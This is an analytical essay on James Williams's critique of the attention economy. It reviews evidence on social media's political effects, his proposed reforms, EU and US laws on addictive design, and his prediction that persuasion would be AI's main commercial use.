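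Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, came closer to isolating cause and effect. Twitter became popular after it advertised at the South by Southwest festival in March 2007. Counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month still had more Twitter users years later. The number of these early users was unrelated to a county's presidential results from 1924 until 2012, so the economists could treat it as close to accidental. They estimate that 10 per cent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's vote share by 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. They found no clear effect on Republican candidates for Congress.

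Twitter users posted far more about Trump than about Clinton, but tweets about him were 70 per cent more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. The economists found that the votes he lost came from independents and moderates, and that Twitter hurt him in the 2016 primaries too. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that content is incidental to effect. Trump got more attention on Twitter than Clinton did, and that attention seems to have lost him votes, because of what people read about him there or what he wrote.

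The study has the same limitation as the survey comparison. Cable news reached counties with many Twitter users and counties with few, so comparing counties would not reveal any votes that Trump's tweets won him through television. He may have lost votes among people who read Twitter and gained more among people who only heard about his tweets. Part of Williams's account would then hold, but editors and producers would matter as much as the designers of feeds.

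### Can a feed change people's politics?

Experiments that change what people see avoid some of these problems. In 2020 researchers working with Meta switched off Facebook's algorithm for some users during the American election and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Bocconi University. But those users had spent years with the algorithm, which might have affected their attitudes before the experiment began.

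Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested what happens when the algorithm is switched on as well as off. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X), they randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* puts the number of users at 4,965. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists,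 and they kept following them after it was switched off.

This is the best evidence yet that a feed built for engagement can change political views, and that the change can last after the feed is turned off. The effects were small, between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, but one of the researchers told PsyPost that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas most people have used such feeds for years. However, the experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with, and Williams's argument is about identity.

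We also can't infer much about 2016 from the experiment. Twitter then leaned Democratic and reduced Trump's vote, while X in 2023 promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. Competition for attention existed in both years, so it cannot by itself explain which side gained. That depends on who posts, who runs the company and what its algorithm favours.

### Polarization and support for democracy

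If digital media were the main cause of the divisions Williams describes, they should have grown fastest among the people who use such media most. But Brown University (2017) reported another study by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, which found that polarization in the United States between 1996 and 2016 grew more among the groups least likely to use the internet. Television may again have spread the effects of social media to people who were not on it, but the trend began well before social media existed.

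People's offline surroundings also seem to matter more than their online connections. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* used a 2020 election survey of 2,420 American voters and found that the politics of their friends and family predicted their vote better than the politics of their Facebook friends. People choose their friends partly for their politics, so this does not show that friends change votes. The result still counts against treating the feed as the main place where political identity forms.

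Williams's last piece of evidence is a decline in support for democracy. He writes that the share of people who call it "essential" to live in a democracy has been in "freefall" in many countries. Drawing on work by the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk, he adds that the share of Americans who approve of military rule doubled in two decades to one in six, and reached 35 per cent among the young and rich. He again points to digital media as one of the few things these countries have in common.

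Even if the figures are sound, they support less than he concludes from them. Someone who no longer calls democracy essential may still prefer it to anything else, and five in six Americans did not approve of military rule. There were no smartphones and no Twitter two decades before Williams wrote, so at least the start of the trend needs another explanation. Young and rich Americans probably did take to smartphones early, which fits his account, but they differ from other Americans in many other ways. To connect the decline to the attention economy, he would need to compare heavy and light users of the same age and income, which he doesn't do.

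## What did Williams want done, and what has been tried?

In the second public extract of his essay, Williams rejects four responses to the attention economy before offering his own: asking users to "just adapt" to distraction, relying on media literacy, telling people to unplug, and waiting for the industry to fix itself. In the extract, he explains only why he rejects unplugging, which he calls "a pessimistic and unsustainable view of technology". He explains in the book why he rejects the other three.

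Williams argues that it is unfair to expect people to adapt to the technology, because that amounts to asking them for more willpower. He doesn't assume that growing up with it will help younger people cope better. He accepts that education in media literacy is necessary but says it is not sufficient. While at Google, he printed Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases and pinned it beside his desk, hoping it would make him less susceptible to them. It didn't help, though one person's experience is weak evidence about what schools could teach. He expects nothing from voluntary restraint by companies, because their structure and finances push them the other way, and he scorns the idea that mindfulness among their employees will change this.

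Williams objects to unplugging on moral grounds. He thinks people should not have to give up a useful tool to escape a design that works against them, much as a town with dirty tap water should clean the supply even if boiling the water makes it safe. His objection applies even if cutting down can work, as suggested by the German experiment in which people felt better after using their phones an hour less each day.

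In the book, he also gives two warnings that bear on later laws. He says reformers should protect adults as well as children, because adults have vulnerabilities too. He also says they should not make addiction the test of a bad design. Clinicians set a high threshold for addiction, and a company whose product stays below it could claim to have done nothing wrong, even if users regret the hours they spend on it.

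### Freedom of attention

Williams wants people to "assert and defend our freedom of attention", meaning their control over what they attend to. He finds a precedent in *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, where liberty begins with "the inward domain of consciousness" and includes "framing the plan of our life to suit our own character". The first phrase covers thinking and feeling, and the second covers choosing how to live. Together they roughly match what Williams calls daylight and starlight. On this view, free speech depends on freedom of attention, because someone who can never keep her mind on a question long enough to form an opinion gains little from the right to publish one.

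Mill's views only partly support Williams, though. Mill wanted to protect people from compulsion by law or public opinion, and he thought that others were free to reason with and persuade someone who was harming only himself. A feed doesn't compel anyone. Williams could reply that Mill meant persuasion that appeals to judgement, whereas a randomly timed reward works even on people who see no reason to keep scrolling. That seems right, but Mill would still have objected to a government deciding for adults which pleasures were bad for them. His principle supports giving people control over their feeds more readily than banning particular designs.

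A more recent precedent is *The Onlife Manifesto*, a 2015 report funded by the European Commission. Williams quotes it in *The Ground of First Struggle* (2018), the book's tenth chapter, on the need for default settings that "respect and protect attentional capabilities".

### Who should change what?

Williams does not blame the designers. He writes in the book that no one becomes an engineer to make people's lives worse, and that "there is no one to blame". He cites a scene in John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* where a bank's representatives evict tenant farmers and explain that the bank is a monster that men made but cannot control. Williams notices that the bankers, not the farmers, bring up the monster. That ought to have worried him more, because it suits the people in charge if nobody is responsible. Executives choose which numbers their teams must raise, and they could choose others.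 A court can make a factory pay for polluting a river without deciding that anyone who works there is wicked, and governments could treat technology companies the same way.

Williams offers no complete programme, and he is not sure that small improvements will be enough. The only change he calls necessary is that advertising should serve people's intentions instead of capturing their attention. Until it does, he wants people to block it. He argues that blocking advertisements is no more theft than leaving the room during a television commercial, and that it may even be a moral obligation. He challenges the makers of phones and browsers to turn blocking on by default, because "aggressive computational persuasion should be opt-in, not opt-out".

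Williams would also let people choose whether to pay for online content or get it in exchange for their attention. But people with money would pay, and everyone else would still have to give up their attention. If freedom of attention is as basic as free speech, nobody should have to buy it. He partly addresses this problem by suggesting online equivalents of public broadcasting.

Some of his proposals concern language. He wants designers to stop calling users "eyeballs", and he sorts persuasive technologies by how closely their goals match the user's and how tightly they constrain the user. A GPS and a self-driving car both match the driver's goal, but the GPS constrains the driver very little and the car constrains the driver a great deal. He calls a game "seductive" if its player wants to stop but finds it hard to. The scheme is useful because it separates how tightly a product constrains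 its users from whether its goals match theirs, and only a mismatch in goals makes a product adversarial in Williams's sense.

Williams expects the most from changing the incentives behind design. Companies could become benefit corporations, a legal form that lets them balance profit against social goals, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has done. Investors could stop funding businesses that merely capture attention. Governments could make companies disclose what they design their products to get users to do, measure the harm to users' attention, and publish the results. Companies that did too much harm might have to buy "attention offsets", like carbon offsets. His precedents are laws against spam and registers of people who do not want sales calls.

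Unlike many critics of the industry, Williams wants companies to know more about their users in some respects. He thinks they should measure people's long-term goals, regrets and particular weaknesses, because a company cannot give people "what they want to want" without finding out what that is. The proposal follows from his view of the will. But a record of what each user finds hard to resist would be valuable to anyone who wanted to exploit it, so it would be safe only after the incentives had changed.

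Williams concludes that none of these reforms will last unless users gain real power over design, and he compares their current position to taxation without representation. He does not explain how a platform's two billion users would exercise that power.

### The Designer's Oath

Williams also drafts an oath for designers, modeled on the Hippocratic Oath. Designers would promise to care about users' success, learn what users intend, align their work with those intentions, and never use people's weaknesses against them. They would also promise to measure the full effect of their work on people's lives, be open about their methods, and encourage users to reflect on their own goals.

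Williams acknowledges that similar oaths for scientists and designers have not caught on. He also notes that medical students swear their oath at graduation, while many designers never studied design. He leaves open whether companies should administer his proposed oath and which of their employees should take it.

A bigger obstacle is the competition for attention. Someone who took the oath at a company that rewards time on site would soon have to break it, disobey instructions or resign. Designers don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for breaking the oath, as doctors can for betraying their patients. The oath might still be useful alongside regulation, since it would give an employee a professional reason to refuse such instructions.

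### Which reform comes first?

Most of these proposals need laws. Williams writes that no worthwhile political reform can come before reform of the attention economy, and if he is right, a distracted public could not pass those laws.

Taken literally, the claim is false. Legislatures have kept passing laws on health, pay and the climate since 2018 without first reforming social media feeds, and surely some of those laws were worth having.

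Williams's best reply is to fall back on the essay's weaker claim, under which reform is harder but still possible. In 2019 he put the point more mildly, telling PAW, the Princeton alumni magazine, that attention was "a first-order issue", because people who want to combat climate change must first pay attention to the right things. In the book he asks whether human attention has a "point of no return", after which people could not recover the capacities they had lost. That question is worth asking only if people have not yet passed that point, and so can still act.

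Reform can also happen without a whole nation concentrating at once. A few officials can draft the rules, and a parliament can pass them while the public is briefly angry, just as Odysseus needed only one clear-headed moment to order his crew to tie him to the mast. This reply explains how Williams's remedies could be adopted, but it weakens his claim that attention must come first. If people can reform the attention economy while still distracted, they can presumably reform other things too.

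### From screen-time tools to European law

The industry first responded around the time of the book, in May and June 2018, when Google and Apple announced tools that show people how long they use their phones and let them set limits on particular apps. By Williams's standard these tools are inadequate, because they leave the feeds unchanged and rely on users to resist them. In the American experiment on digital addiction, limits of this kind removed less than half of the use that the economists attributed to poor self-control.

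European regulators have targeted the designs themselves under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission thought the app's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission can fine TikTok's parent company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

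In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reported on the news site The Next Web that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. These cases concern the mechanism that Williams described, regardless of what the videos contain. But preliminary findings are accusations that the companies can still contest.

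Late in 2026 the Commission also proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, covers adults as well as children. According to Stanciuc (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), services would have to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

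The features, which include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (Williams's own example), would stay on until the user turned them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. *The Onlife Manifesto* had recommended this kind of protective default eleven years earlier, with Commission funding.

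Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate. Williams made a similar complaint in 2018, writing that the EU's cookie rules gave someone who visits thirty websites a day thirty more decisions to make, and that companies tested and redesigned the banners until people agreed. An off switch is less of a burden if people need to use it only once, but a company that profits from streaks has an incentive to hide it. The proposal would ban designs that undermine compliance, so much would depend on enforcement.

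American lawmakers have concentrated on children. In 2024 New York and California passed laws against giving minors "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. Similar rules for adults could violate the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court held that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards. Williams had complained that the amendment protects speech but not attention, and under this ruling it may also protect feeds. The majority did not decide whether it protects algorithms that respond only to how users behave, which are the kind that worries Williams most.

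### Children, consumers or citizens?

Most of this protects people's health, above all children's. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* describes the case against Meta as being about addictive use, "particularly among children and vulnerable adults". In November 2026 the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time over feeds that keep showing people videos about sadness or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* identifies the harm as damage to mental health. The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to assess risks to elections and civic debate, so the Commission could have taken up Williams's political concern under the same law.

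The Digital Fairness Act is closer to what he wanted, because it treats adults as consumers whose choices companies can distort, whether or not anyone falls ill. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", so the law could apply even when nobody buys anything. The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Such a law easily accommodates Williams's complaint that products take people's time for purposes that are not their own.

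The proposal does less about advertising than Williams wanted. He asked why governments that regulate advertising to children should not also regulate advertising aimed at "the child within us". The Commission's preferred option originally included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal's article on targeted advertising leaves out this ban and covers minors and sensitive personal data. Companies also would not have to collect more data to find out which users are minors. This protects privacy, but it is contrary to Williams's view that companies may have a duty to learn where their users are vulnerable.

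Even a strong consumer law would not give Williams what he wanted for politics. An off switch lets a person protect her own time, but it doesn't change the news she reads, which a journalist may have written after a day on Twitter. Williams told PAW in 2019 that Twitter had "essentially colonized" journalism and that the attention economy therefore reached even people who didn't use smartphones. The research on Trump's retweets and press coverage supports him on this point. If he is right, protecting citizens would also require newsrooms to change how they choose stories, and neither an off switch nor an oath for designers would bring that about.

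### Was persuasion AI's "killer app"?

In 2018 Williams predicted that persuasion might prove to be the "killer app" for artificial intelligence, the use that makes a technology take off. Much of the leading research took place at companies that made their money from advertising, so he expected them to apply it there first. He also thought advertising suited the technology because, like chess or an Atari game, it involves many possible inputs and one clear measure of success, usually a purchase.

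He supports the prediction by claiming that one of the first projects Google's DeepMind gave AlphaGo, the program that beat the human world champion at the board game Go, was to improve YouTube's recommendations. This is doubtful as he words it, because DeepMind built AlphaGo to choose Go moves, and a program of that kind cannot rank videos. One of the two articles he cites also dates from June 2015, seven months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. DeepMind may have used related learning methods on YouTube, which would be enough for his argument, but that would not put the champion Go player "on the other side of your screen".

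The prediction was half right. Companies do use AI to choose posts and target advertisements, and the experiment on X showed that a feed chosen this way can shift people's political views. But chatbots brought AI to the general public, and people took them up for help with writing, programming and questions, not because they were good at persuasion.

Williams's comparison with games also fits advertising better than politics. An advertiser can see whether someone bought the shoes, but a campaign rarely learns whether a particular voter changed her mind, so a campaign's algorithm has less feedback to learn from. Chatbots could provide some of that feedback, because people tell chatbots what they think.

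Microsoft put advertising into its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026. Williams need not object to advertisements that help users with what they have just asked for, since he defended search advertising on those grounds. But people also tell chatbots about their plans and worries, which gives companies the knowledge of users' deeper goals that he wanted them to have. A company could use that knowledge to help users or to keep them talking. The Commission seems to have the second possibility in mind, since its proposed off switch would also apply to certain interactions with AI.
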